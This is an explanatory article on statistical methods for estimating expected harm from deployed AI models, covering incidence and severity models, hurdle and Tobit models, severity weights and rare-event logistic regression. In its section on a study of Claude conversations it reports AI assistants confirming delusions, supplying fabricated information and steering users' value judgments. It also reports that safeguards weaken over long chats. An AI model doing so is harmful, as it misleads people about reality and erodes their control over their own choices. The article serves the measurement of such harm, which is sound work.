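# Estimating expected harm from deployed AI models with separate models of incidence and severity

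## Why average harm is hard to estimate when most interactions are harmless

The expected harm of an AI model in public use is the average harm per interaction, including harmless interactions. Estimates of it come from a harm log, which gives each interaction a harm score. An interaction can be a message, a conversation or a complete run of an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps), as long as the log uses the same unit throughout. Most interactions do no harm and score zero, a few do a little harm and a very few do a lot, which makes the average harder to estimate precisely than the size of the log would suggest.

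Researchers in other fields worked with data like this long before AI. *The variable selection of two-part regression model for semicontinuous data* lists insurance claims, health spending and rainfall among the examples. Statisticians in these fields often split the average into two parts, incidence and severity. Incidence, π, is the probability that a score is above zero. Severity is the size of the score when it is above zero, and m is its mean. A two-part model has one equation for whether harm occurs and another for its size.

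Consider an invented log of 1,000,000 interactions, most of them about technical questions and the rest about personal advice.

| Topic | Interactions | Harmful | Incidence | Mean severity | Total harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 900,000 | 90 | 0.010% | 2 | 180 | 0.0002 |
| Personal advice | 100,000 | 500 | 0.500% | 10 | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 590 | 0.059% | 8.78 | 5,180 | 0.00518 |

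Personal advice makes up a tenth of the traffic but 96.5% of the expected harm. Its incidence of harm is 50 times that of technical questions and its mean severity is 5 times theirs, so its expected harm per interaction is 250 times as high. The overall average of 0.00518 describes neither group well and depends heavily on the mix. If personal advice grew to a fifth of interactions and nothing else changed, the average would nearly double, to 0.01016.

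### The plain average

The obvious estimate of expected harm is total harm divided by the number of interactions. This estimate is unbiased, which means that the averages from many random samples would centre on the true value, but the average from any single sample can still be far from it.

Suppose that every harmful technical interaction scores exactly 2 and every harmful personal one exactly 10, which keeps the variation as small as the table allows. The standard deviation of the harm score is then about 0.224, or 43 times the mean. A random sample of 10,000 interactions would contain about six harmful ones, and the standard error of its average would be 43% of the true mean. About 55% of samples of 1,000 would contain no harmful interactions, so their average would be exactly zero. Even if the full million interactions are treated as a sample from a longer stream of traffic, the standard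 error is a little over 4% of the mean. These standard errors would be larger if severity varied within each topic.

Rare extreme scores affect the estimate most. If one harmless interaction among the million in the log had instead scored 1,000, total harm would have risen 19%, from 5,180 to 6,180.

Health economists face the same difficulty with the cost of care, where a few patients account for much of the spending. Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010) reviewed 97 papers in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*. They found that methods based on the sample mean give unbiased results for randomised data, but are sensitive to extreme values and likely to be inefficient in small and medium samples. They recommended the simple methods for large samples. The same advice applies to harm logs, but a log counts as a large sample only if it contains many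 harmful interactions. In the example, all the information about severity comes from 590 records, and for technical questions from only 90.

### Why linear regression suits such data badly

Besides the overall average, developers usually want to know how expected harm varies with covariates, which are recorded features such as topic or model version. The standard tool is ordinary least squares regression, which predicts harm as a weighted sum of the covariates, using the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors.

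With topic as the only covariate, least squares returns the two group means, 0.0002 and 0.05, exactly. It can go wrong when a covariate takes several values and the regression fits a straight line through them. Suppose that conversations come in equal numbers as short, medium and long, coded 0, 1 and 2, with mean harm of 0, 0 and 0.06. The fitted line predicts −0.01 for short conversations, even though the harm score cannot be negative. This is also why the literature can seem inconsistent. *Marginalized Two Part Models for Generalized Gamma Family of Distributions* (2015) reports bias in least squares when there are many zeros, while Mihaylova and colleagues call it unbiased for randomised comparisons. Those comparisons only require the difference between two group means, which least squares estimates without bias even though it is biased when it fits a straight line to a curved relationship.

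Unequal variance in the scores causes a separate problem. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) points out that an outcome with a floor at zero almost has to have unequal variance, because it has little room to vary where its mean is close to zero. In the example, the variance is about 0.0004 for technical questions and 0.50 for personal advice, a ratio of more than 1,200. Textbook standard errors for least squares are based on a single common variance. Here they would be about eleven times too large for the technical mean, which makes them larger than the mean itself, and about three times too small for the personal-advice mean. Correcting the standard errors for unequal variance would still leave the impossible predictions in place.

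It also doesn't remove the sensitivity to outliers, because squaring errors gives the largest ones the most influence. Duan, Manning and Morris (1983) compared models of the demand for medical care by fitting them to one part of an experiment's data and using them to forecast another part. Simple comparisons of group means did worse, which they attributed to sensitivity to outliers.

A common response is to take logarithms, adding 1 first because zero has no logarithm. Capponi and Qu review the objections to this, including that the results depend on the units of measurement. In the example, a severity of 10 is five times a severity of 2, but only 2.2 times as large after the transformation. If the same severities were scored in hundredths of a point, as 1,000 and 200, the transformed ratio would be 1.3. This is a serious defect because the choice of units for a harm score is largely arbitrary.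 Mihaylova and colleagues add that covariates may affect the zeros differently from the positive values, which a single equation for the logarithm cannot represent.

### Expected harm as a product

Write Y for the harm score and x for the covariates. By the law of total expectation, an overall average equals the average within each case, weighted by the probability of that case. A harm score has two cases, zero and above zero:

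E[Y | x] = P(Y = 0 | x) × 0 + P(Y > 0 | x) × E[Y | Y > 0, x]

The first term vanishes because a harmless interaction contributes nothing. The second is incidence times mean severity:

E[Y | x] = π(x) m(x)

For personal advice this gives 0.005 × 10 = 0.05, and for the whole log 0.00059 × 8.78 = 0.00518. The identity holds for any non-negative score with a finite mean, even if incidence and severity are not independent.

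On its own it improves nothing. Without covariates, the estimated incidence is 590/1,000,000 and the estimated mean severity is 5,180/590. The 590s cancel and the product is the plain average again. Any gain has to come from what an analyst puts into each part. All million interactions bear on incidence, so that part can support many covariates, while the 590 bearing on severity may support only a few. A covariate can also raise one part and lower the other, which a single regression on Y would hide. (A Tweedie model, which insurers use in setting prices, estimates the same mean with a single distribution.)

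The second part is easy to misread because m(x) describes only interactions that turned out harmful. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) considers two-part models reasonable for estimating the average outcome given a treatment, but often inappropriate for measuring the treatment's causal effect on the size of positive outcomes. Suppose the developer in the example prevents all 90 technical harms and changes nothing else. Incidence falls to 0.05% and expected harm to 0.005. Mean severity rises from 8.78 to 10 although no interaction became worse, so someone who looked at severity alone would wrongly conclude that the fix had increased harm.

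Facebook applied the same formula to online harm in 2018. Schultz, then the company's vice president of analytics, wrote in *Hard Questions* that the total impact of bad content equals the number of views of violating content times the impact of each view. Dividing by all views on the site gives the average impact per view, which is the share of views that fall on violating content times the mean impact of such a view. Facebook calls this share prevalence, and it is incidence measured per view. The company estimated it by labelling a sample of content in which a post with a million views was a million times more likely to appear than a post with one view.

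Schultz gave no number for the other factor. He wrote that the company could not numerically compare the impact of terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse, so it put types of harm into categories and prioritized among them. For example, a nude image that a man posts to take revenge on a former partner goes ahead of other nude images in the removal queue. This ranking is enough to decide what to remove first, but it cannot supply m, because multiplying a percentage by a rank gives a meaningless result.

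### Hurdle, Tobit and zero-inflated models

*The variable selection of two-part regression model for semicontinuous data* credits Aitchison with describing data made up of zeros and positive values, in 1955, as a mixture of a proportion of zeros and a continuous distribution. Three families of regression model developed around this idea, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about what produces a zero.

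The Tobit model, introduced by James Tobin in 1958, assumes that a single hidden variable determines each recorded value. The record shows the hidden value if it is above a threshold and zero if it is below. Zeros are therefore censored values, like the readings of a scale that cannot register anything under a gram. For a harm log, this would mean that every interaction has some degree of harmfulness, and that a zero marks a degree too low to register.

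Because a single hidden variable determines both whether harm occurs and how large it is, the same coefficients apply to both. This is a strong constraint, and the invented log doesn't satisfy it. Suppose the hidden variable follows a normal curve with the same spread for both topics and a threshold at zero. Incidences of 0.01% for technical interactions and 0.5% for personal-advice interactions then place the group means 3.72 and 2.58 standard deviations below the threshold. With those means, harmful personal-advice interactions should be about 1.3 times as severe, on average, as harmful technical ones, but in the log they are 5 times as severe.

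Cragg (1971), in *Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables*, removed the constraint. He applied his models to purchases of durable goods. In any given period most consumers buy nothing, and those who do buy may spend widely varying amounts. In Cragg's models the amount can depend on different variables from those that determine whether a purchase happens, or on the same variables with different weights. *A probit- log- skew-normal mixture model for repeated measures data* describes the form he suggested as a probit equation for whether the amount is zero or positive, and a normal distribution cut off at zero for the positive amounts. The probit equation uses the normal curve to turn a weighted sum into a probability.

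The name "hurdle model" refers to the same construction, in which an outcome must clear the hurdle of being above zero before the second part applies. John Mullahy developed hurdle models for counts in 1986. In the version that Capponi and Qu set out, the positive counts follow a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of independent events) with the zeros cut off, and an extra parameter β adjusts the probability of a zero. The model reduces to the ordinary Poisson model when β = 1 and produces more zeros than that model allows when β is below 1. In every hurdle model, all the zeros come from the first part. They are real zeros, which *Marginalized Two Part Models for Generalized Gamma Family of Distributions* describes as valid responses rather than stand-ins for censored data.

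Zero-inflated models give zeros two sources. Lambert (1992), in *Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression, With an Application to Defects in Manufacturing*, worked with soldering defects on circuit boards at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Of 675 areas on the boards, 81% had no defects, while the richest Poisson model predicted 71%. The same model also predicted too few bad areas: 5.2% had nine defects or more, against a predicted 3.7%. Lambert's explanation was that the process drifts between a perfect state, in which defects hardly ever occur, and an imperfect state, in which they may or may not occur. Some zeros come from the perfect state and others from luck in the imperfect one. With ω for the probability of the perfect state and λ for the mean count in the imperfect state,

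P(Y = 0) = ω + (1 − ω)e^(−λ)  and  E[Y] = (1 − ω)λ

The mean is again a product, but its factors are the share of cases in the imperfect state and the mean count in that state, λ, rather than incidence and mean severity. With ω = 0.5 and λ = 1, half of all cases are in the imperfect state, but only 31.6% of cases have a positive count, and those counts average 1.58. Both pairs of factors multiply to 0.5.

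Lambert's model suits counts of harmful events per user or per period. Some users never raise a subject on which the AI model could hurt them, while others do but come to no harm that month. Feng (2021), in *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data*, calls the zeros from the first group structural zeros and those from the second sampling zeros. She also shows that zero-inflated and hurdle models often describe the same data equally well, because a zero-inflated model can take the form of a hurdle model as long as no combination of covariates produces fewer zeros than the count distribution predicts. Where one does, only the hurdle model works. For a continuous harm score attached to a single interaction, there is no choice to make between the two. A distribution such as the gamma covers only positive values, so all the zeros come from one source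 and the model is a hurdle model even if it is called zero-inflated.

The choice between a Tobit and a hurdle model does matter. In *Comparing Tobit and Two-Part Hurdle Models for Semi-Continuous Longitudinal Data*, Bandreddi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that a Tobit model is a special case of a hurdle model with a probit first part. In this special case, each coefficient in the first part must equal the matching coefficient for size divided by the residual standard deviation, except for the intercept, which also absorbs the threshold. They then simulated 1,000 subjects with five measurements each, repeated every scenario 1,000 times, and fitted both models to see how well each recovered the effect of time on the size of the outcome.

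| Source of the simulated data | True effect | Hurdle estimate | Tobit estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle model that satisfies the Tobit constraints | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| Hurdle model in which zeros have their own cause | 1.000 | 1.005 | 1.348 |
| Hurdle model in which time affects size but not occurrence | 0.400 | 0.404 | 0.288 |
| Tobit model | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.398 |

When a separate process produced the zeros, the Tobit model overstated the effect of time by about a third. It also estimated the intercept at −1.597 when the true value was −0.200, because it could only account for the extra zeros by shifting the whole hidden distribution downward. The hurdle model predictably did well on data from a hurdle model. The last row is better evidence in its favour, because it shows that the hurdle model did almost as well as the Tobit model even when the data came from a Tobit model.

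The simulation is still very different from a harm log. In the scenario with a separate cause for zeros, the parameters imply that a little under a quarter of the observations are zero, compared with 99.94% in the invented log. The choice of model also does not always change the answer, since Bandreddi and colleagues obtained broadly similar results on real data about mutated blood cells from a Tobit model, a hurdle model and a linear model of the positive values alone. They still advise against using a Tobit model without also using a hurdle model, because nobody can check the shape of the hidden distribution below the threshold.

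The hurdle model is the natural starting point for a harm log, because most interactions (a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, say) have no hidden quantity of harm just below the threshold. But it treats every zero as a true absence of harm, and some zeros will be harms that nobody recorded, such as bad advice that a user followed a week later. A similar problem arises in genomics experiments that count contacts between stretches of DNA, where a zero can mean that there was no contact or that the instrument missed one. *A Probabilistic Model for Zero-Inflated Count Tensors with Structured Latent Representations* (Tuzhilina and Zhen, 2026) uses a zero-inflated model to distinguish these cases, which is possible because neighbouring stretches of DNA and similar cells behave alike. A harm log may have no comparable structure. If reviewers missed half of the harmful interactions at random,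 estimated incidence and expected harm would both halve, mean severity would not change, and a hurdle model would fit the log just as well.

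## Deciding what counts as harm and putting it on a scale

Before fitting a model, researchers have to decide what unit to score, whether a risk of harm is enough to count, and what number to assign to each degree of harm. Any of these decisions can change the estimate severalfold for the same conversations.

### The unit that gets the score

Suppose 200 users each have five conversations of ten messages, which makes 1,000 conversations and 10,000 messages. Two of the users have two harmful conversations each. Every harmful conversation contains five harmful messages, and every harmful message scores 2, so total harm is 40.

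| Unit | Units in the log | Harmful units | Incidence | Mean severity | Expected harm per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.004 |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 10 | 0.04 |
| User | 200 | 2 | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |

In this table, the score of a conversation or user is the sum of its message scores. Total harm therefore stays at 40, and expected harm per conversation is ten times expected harm per message because each conversation has ten messages. The changes in incidence and mean severity depend on how the harmful messages are distributed. Here they are clustered, so moving from messages to conversations only doubles incidence but raises mean severity fivefold. If the 20 harmful messages had been in 20 different conversations, incidence would have risen tenfold, to 2%, and mean severity would have stayed at 2.

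A conversation can also be given the score of its worst message instead of the sum of its messages' scores. The four harmful conversations then score 2 each, and expected harm per conversation is 0.008, a fifth of the figure in the table. This rule makes sense when repetition adds no harm, as when a model gives the same dangerous instruction five times. A sum suits insults better, because five separate insults are probably worse than one.

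Real traffic shows the same clustering. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users active in a given week, and the share of messages, that show signs of distress or attachment. These signs are not the same as harm from the model.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
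| Possible suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The ratio for suicide would be higher if both figures counted the same signs, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure only explicit ones. If users sent an average of 70 messages a week (an invented number), a thousand users would send seven messages a week with signs of psychosis or mania. Only 0.7 of those users would show such signs, so each would send ten of these messages on average. OpenAI warns that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers substantially.

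Evaluators can't calculate a rate per conversation from a rate per message by assuming that messages are independent. In a post about people in crisis, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, so the hundredth message may carry more risk than the first. OpenAI later wrote, in a discussion of context in sensitive conversations, that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. A reviewer who sees those messages one at a time would score each of them zero, because each looks harmless out of context. Similarly, an agent's deletion of a file may be harmless on its own but disastrous if the agent has already deleted the backup, which is a reason to score the complete run.

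### Potential harm and harm that happened

A transcript usually ends before the user acts on the model's response. If a model tells someone to stop taking a prescribed drug, the transcript contains the advice but not what the person did next. Reviewers can score the harm the advice could do, or only the harm the transcript shows.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a harm and puts it on a scale. It is the first large study of how conversations with an AI assistant might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices, an effect it calls situational disempowerment. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

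Transcripts seldom reveal a user's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential. Their analogy is a doctor, who controls access to prescriptions and shapes a patient's understanding of their own health. That position creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never abuses it. The study covers three kinds:

- reality distortion potential, where the AI could give the user false beliefs;
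- value judgment distortion potential, where the user hands moral judgments to the AI;
- action distortion potential, where the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values.

Potential harm becomes actual when the user adopts the false belief, or judges or acts in a way that conflicts with their own values. Sometimes the conversation shows this, for example when a user returns to say they regret sending a message the AI wrote.

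### Rates in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233 (7.35%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also rated four amplifying factors, such as the user's vulnerability. When it rated a potential as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the potential had been realized.

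In a mild case of reality distortion, the AI might fail to correct a mistaken statistic. In a moderate case it supports a questionable belief, and in a severe one it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. Much of what people would call harm falls outside these scales. The screener removed conversations where users showed malicious intent, and the instructions for reality distortion exclude failed tasks such as wrong calculations. A conversation where Claude helps a fraudster or miscalculates a loan can therefore count as zero.

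Of the three kinds of potential, reality distortion was the most common at the severe level, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for the other levels.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
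| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Incidence depends heavily on how severe a case must be to count as harm. In a single set of ratings, the incidence of reality distortion potential is about 2.2% if mild cases count, 0.48% if only moderate and severe cases count, and 0.076% if only severe cases count, a 28-fold range.

Actualized harm was rarer. The classifiers found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and of actualized action distortion in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). They found no actualized value judgment distortion. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and about 10% of these showed signs of actualized distortion. About 13,200 had moderate or severe action distortion potential, and about 2% of these showed such signs.

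The choice between potential and actualized harm can change which topic looks worst. In Anthropic's charts, relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential, at about 9.5%, compared with 6.2% for society and culture (the paper's text gives roughly 8% and 5%). Society and culture had the highest rate of actualized disempowerment, at about 0.65%, but relationships and lifestyle was close behind at 0.57%.

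Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actualized harm are probably lower bounds. The classifiers can detect harm only if the user reveals it in the same conversation, and someone who regrets a message the next day may never return to say so. Other users may not realise that anything went wrong. Most users who showed signs of actualized reality distortion expressed continued belief, not regret. The researchers also didn't look for actualized harm in conversations that the screener had removed or that had only mild potential for harm, which is another reason the rates are probably lower bounds.

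These reasons all concern missed cases. False alarms would push the rates up, and there is little evidence about them. The researchers adjusted the instructions for the actualized classifiers until the output matched their own judgment on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious detections in the larger dataset from which the examples came. But even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of the 13,200 conversations with action distortion potential, those errors would make up about half of its 270 detections.

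In a fuller test of the ratings of potential, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of potential and the four amplifying factors, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the human label exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. A classifier that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every label except "severe", so the 96% is less impressive than it sounds. Errors of one level also matter for expected harm, since confusing "none" with "mild" changes incidence and confusing "moderate" with "severe" changes mean severity. The test conversations were also unusual because they were in English, came from users who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and included extra severe cases.

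In a separate test on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, the screener removed 11.7% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated as having moderate or severe potential, and a larger share of the mild ones. This lowers the measured incidence unless an analyst corrects for it. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

### Turning levels into numbers

Mild, moderate and severe are ordered, but the order doesn't determine whether a severe case is three times or a hundred times as bad as a mild one. Average harm depends on that ratio, so calculating it requires a numerical weight for each level. "None" gets a weight of zero. Only the ratios between the other weights affect comparisons, because doubling all the weights doubles every estimate.

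Suppose that two models have each had 100,000 conversations, and that reviewers rated them as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 400 | 300 |
| Severe | 80 | 150 |
| Incidence | 2.08% | 1.45% |
| Mean severity with weights 1, 2, 3 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| Expected harm with weights 1, 2, 3 | 0.0264 | 0.0205 |
| Mean severity with weights 1, 10, 100 | 6.54 | 13.10 |
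| Expected harm with weights 1, 10, 100 | 0.136 | 0.190 |

Model A does 29% more harm per conversation than model B if the three levels of severity are weighted 1, 2 and 3, but 28% less if they are weighted 1, 10 and 100. Both sets of weights are defensible. A developer who uses the first set accepts that preventing three mild cases is worth as much as preventing one severe case, while a developer who uses the second accepts that it takes a hundred mild cases to equal one severe case. Data from more conversations would not settle which weights to use, because the two developers disagree about values.

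Some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. With w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights of mild, moderate and severe,

E[Y] = w₁ P(mild or worse) + (w₂ − w₁) P(moderate or worse) + (w₃ − w₂) P(severe)

If one model has a smaller share of conversations at or above each of the three severity thresholds, it has lower expected harm under any weights that rise with severity. Compared with Model A, Model B has fewer conversations that are mild or worse (1.45% against 2.08%) and fewer that are moderate or worse (0.45% against 0.48%), but more that are severe (0.15% against 0.08%), so which model has lower expected harm depends on the weights. With mild weighted at 1 and moderate at 2, Model B has lower expected harm when the weight for severe is below about 11.4, and Model A does when it is higher.

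The ranking of harms for Claude also depends on the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the expected score per conversation is 0.039 for action distortion potential and 0.027 for reality distortion potential. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, reality distortion potential scores slightly higher, at 0.134 against 0.126, because its severe cases are between four and five times as common.

Weights are easy to miss when a scoring system produces numbers from the start. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) used AI judges to assess eleven language models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts, partly on severity scales from 1 to 10. They converted each rating x to (x − 1)/9, which assumes that neighbouring ratings are equally far apart. A 10 therefore counts three times as much as a 4, although nobody asked the judges to compare the two. The researchers are more explicit about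 the coefficients that combine different aspects of bias, which they describe as "stakeholder risk preferences" that others might reasonably set differently. They also state that their scores do not estimate real-world rates of harm.

The safest practice is to store the original level for every interaction and apply the weights afterwards. If a developer also publishes the number of interactions at each level, readers who disagree with its weights can use their own.

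### A model that keeps the levels ordered

An analyst can postpone the choice of weights by modelling the levels directly. *Linked-Tucker Factorized Individualized Regression for Paired Multivariate Categorical Outcomes* (Roy, Gaskins and colleagues, 2026) does this with dental records from the Iowa Fluoride Study, which has followed people since their birth in the 1990s. The records grade decay on each tooth surface from 0 to 4 and fluorosis (a change in the enamel from excess fluoride) from 0 to 3, and a large share of both sets of grades are zeros.

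Their hurdle-ordinal model has one equation for whether there is any disease and another for its level where there is some. Applied to a harm log, with L for the level (1 for mild, 2 for moderate, 3 for severe), its basic form is

log[π(x) / (1 − π(x))] = a + bx

log[P(L ≤ k | L > 0, x) / P(L > k | L > 0, x)] = c_k − dx, for k = 1, 2

The first equation is a logistic regression for incidence. In the second, the cutpoints c₁ and c₂ divide harmful interactions into three levels, and a positive d shifts interactions towards the higher levels as x increases. Raising x by one unit multiplies the odds of being above either cutpoint by the same factor, e^d, so statisticians call this a proportional-odds model. It would fit badly if a new version of an AI model made severe cases more common among harmful interactions but left the share of mild ones unchanged.

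For example, let c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 and d = 1. When x = 0, 73% of harmful interactions are mild, 22% moderate and 5% severe. When x = 1, the shares are 50%, 38% and 12%. The shift toward more severe harm is clear without using any weights.

Roy and colleagues used a much more elaborate version, with coefficients that vary by person, location in the mouth and age. They found that fluoride exposure was associated with higher odds of fluorosis and worse fluorosis in affected teeth, while soft drinks consistently raised the probability of decay.

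The output is a probability for each level, however, and expected harm requires one more step:

E[Y | x] = π(x) × [w₁ P(L = 1 | L > 0, x) + w₂ P(L = 2 | L > 0, x) + w₃ P(L = 3 | L > 0, x)]

In the example, moving from x = 0 to x = 1 raises mean severity by 23%, from 1.32 to 1.62, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, mean severity more than doubles, from 7.7 to 16.2. The result therefore depends on the choice of weights, but an analyst can try several sets without refitting anything.

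### Keeping probability out of the severity score

Multiplying incidence by severity gives the correct expected harm only if the calculation counts each probability once. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about medication 100 times in 10,000 conversations. One in ten users who receive the advice follow it and come to harm, and each harm scores 50. Total harm is 500, or 0.05 per conversation.

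An analyst can reach 0.05 by counting the ten people who came to harm (0.1% × 50), or by counting all 100 pieces of advice and including the chance of harm (1% × 0.1 × 50). Multiplying 1% by 50 treats all 100 pieces of advice as if they had caused harm and gives 0.5, which is ten times too high. It is harder to spot the opposite mistake, in which reviewers rating how serious the advice is lower the score from 50 to 5 because they expect most people to ignore it. If the analyst then multiplies by the one-in-ten chance of harm, the calculation includes that chance twice and gives 0.005 (1% × 0.1 × 5), which is ten times too low.

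Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, define the expected harm of a language model's response to a harmful request as its severity multiplied by the probability that the user carries it out. Severity, rated from 1 to 5, is the harm that would follow if the user succeeded. To estimate the probability, they rate how much expertise, equipment, time and legal risk the plan involves, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), and assume that plans with higher ratings are less likely to succeed. Instructions for building a nuclear weapon would score high on severity and low on likelihood.

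Their metric has the same name as the average over all interactions, but it covers only a response that the model has already given. An average over real traffic also requires the share of interactions that contain such responses. In addition, the metric's cost and severity scores only rank outcomes. A plan with a cost of 2 is easier than one with a cost of 4, but we can't tell from the scores how much more probable it is, and a severity of 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2.

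The probability of harm also depends on the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge assessed each answer with and without a profile of the person asking. Both times, it separately rated the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the adequacy of any safeguards from 1 to 7. When the judge had a profile, it rated likelihood and safeguards for that user but kept the same "objective" scale for severity.

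The judge then merged the three ratings into one safety score. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 out of 7 without the profile to 3 with it. The exact size of the drop is doubtful because Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against experts, and because its instructions allowed it to subtract another point for highly vulnerable users, whose circumstances the likelihood rating already reflected. For a harm log, the separate ratings are more useful than the merged score, which would bring likelihood back into severity. Even the separate ratings need care, because vulnerability can affect both likelihood and severity. For example, a $500 loss can be an inconvenience to one person but cause another to miss a rent payment.

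The severity levels in the Claude study also mix severity with incidence. For reality distortion, Sharma and colleagues told the classifier to consider how high the stakes were, how often the problem recurred, how confidently the AI spoke and how much the user pushed back. The stakes are part of severity, but pushback mainly affects the probability that the user will adopt the false belief, and recurrence would count towards incidence if the unit were a message. These levels are useful for finding the most worrying conversations. However, an analyst who weighted them and then multiplied by 10%, the share of cases in which the distortion became actual, would count the user's resistance twice.

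## Estimating how often harm occurs

To estimate incidence, an analyst only needs to know whether each interaction did harm, so they recode every score above zero as 1. The usual model for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression.

### A logistic model

With K covariates, the model is

log[π(x) / (1 − π(x))] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_K x_K

The ratio inside the logarithm is the odds of harm, which is the probability that harm occurs divided by the probability that it does not. Log odds can take any value, and converting them back always gives a probability between 0 and 1. The model therefore avoids the negative probabilities that a straight line can produce.

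In the invented log from the first section, 90 of 900,000 technical interactions and 500 of 100,000 personal-advice interactions were harmful. Let x be 1 for personal advice and 0 for technical questions. The intercept b₀ is −9.21, the log odds of an incidence of 0.01%. The coefficient b₁ is 3.917, and e^3.917 is 50.2, so the odds of harm are 50.2 times as high for personal advice. This odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two incidences, which is 50, because odds and probabilities barely differ when harm is rare. If harm were common, with incidences of 20% and 60%, the ratio of the incidences would be 3 but the odds ratio would be 6.

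A numerical covariate works the same way. If the coefficient for conversation length is 0.1 per message, each extra message multiplies the odds of harm by 1.105, and ten extra messages multiply them by 2.72. The effects of different covariates also multiply, so if a new model version halves the odds, the equation halves them for both topics. An analyst who suspects that the new version helps only with technical questions has to add a separate term for the combination of version and topic.

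Software normally fits the model by maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016) point out in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* that with this method the average predicted probability always equals the observed share of events. The predictions for the million interactions therefore add up to exactly 590.

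The precision of the coefficients depends almost entirely on the harmful cases. With two groups, the standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts:

√(1/90 + 1/500 + 1/899,910 + 1/99,500) = 0.115

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 63 for the odds ratio. The harmless interactions account for less than a thousandth of the sum under the square root, so doubling their number would hardly narrow the interval. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) makes the same point for logistic models in general and applies it to wars, which broke out in only 0.34% of its 303,814 records of pairs of countries.

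### When harmful cases are few

King and Zeng also warn that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events. For a simple model with one covariate whose coefficient is already known, they approximate the bias in the intercept as

(π̄ − 0.5) / [nπ̄(1 − π̄)]

where n is the number of observations and π̄ the average incidence. For rare harm this is about −1/(2k), where k is the number of harmful cases. With 590 cases the bias is negligible. With five it is −0.1, which lowers the predicted odds by about 10%.

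The coefficients can be biased even though the predictions add up to the observed total, because coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the expected number of harmful cases is 5, and that samples contain 3 or 7 equally often. The average count is exactly 5, but the average of log 3 and log 7 is about log 4.6, which is less than log 5. Correcting the coefficients therefore makes the average predicted probability too high. Expected harm depends on the probabilities, so the correction is usually not worth making when estimating it.

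A worse problem arises when a group has no harmful cases. If the log also contained 2,000 creative-writing interactions, none of them harmful, maximum likelihood would predict an incidence of zero for this topic, which requires a coefficient of minus infinity. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!*, describe this as the simplest case of separation, in which a covariate or combination of covariates predicts some outcomes perfectly. Software may still print a finite coefficient, but its value depends on when the program stopped searching.

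The most common remedy is Firth's correction, which adds a penalty to the likelihood and keeps every coefficient finite. When each group has its own rate, the correction is equivalent to adding half a harmful and half a harmless interaction to each group. The estimate for creative writing becomes 0.5/2,001, or 0.025%. This is two and a half times the incidence for technical questions, even though the creative writing sample contains no harmful interactions.

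Puhr and colleagues illustrate the side effect with an example in which 5 of 100 people in group A and 1 of 5 people in group B have an event. They propose two corrections, FLIC and FLAC. FLIC keeps Firth's other coefficients but re-estimates the intercept so that the average prediction is right. FLAC adds a covariate that distinguishes the real observations from the artificial ones.

| Method | Group A | Group B | Average |
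|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.00% | 20.00% | 5.71% |
| Firth's correction | 5.44% | 25.00% | 6.38% |
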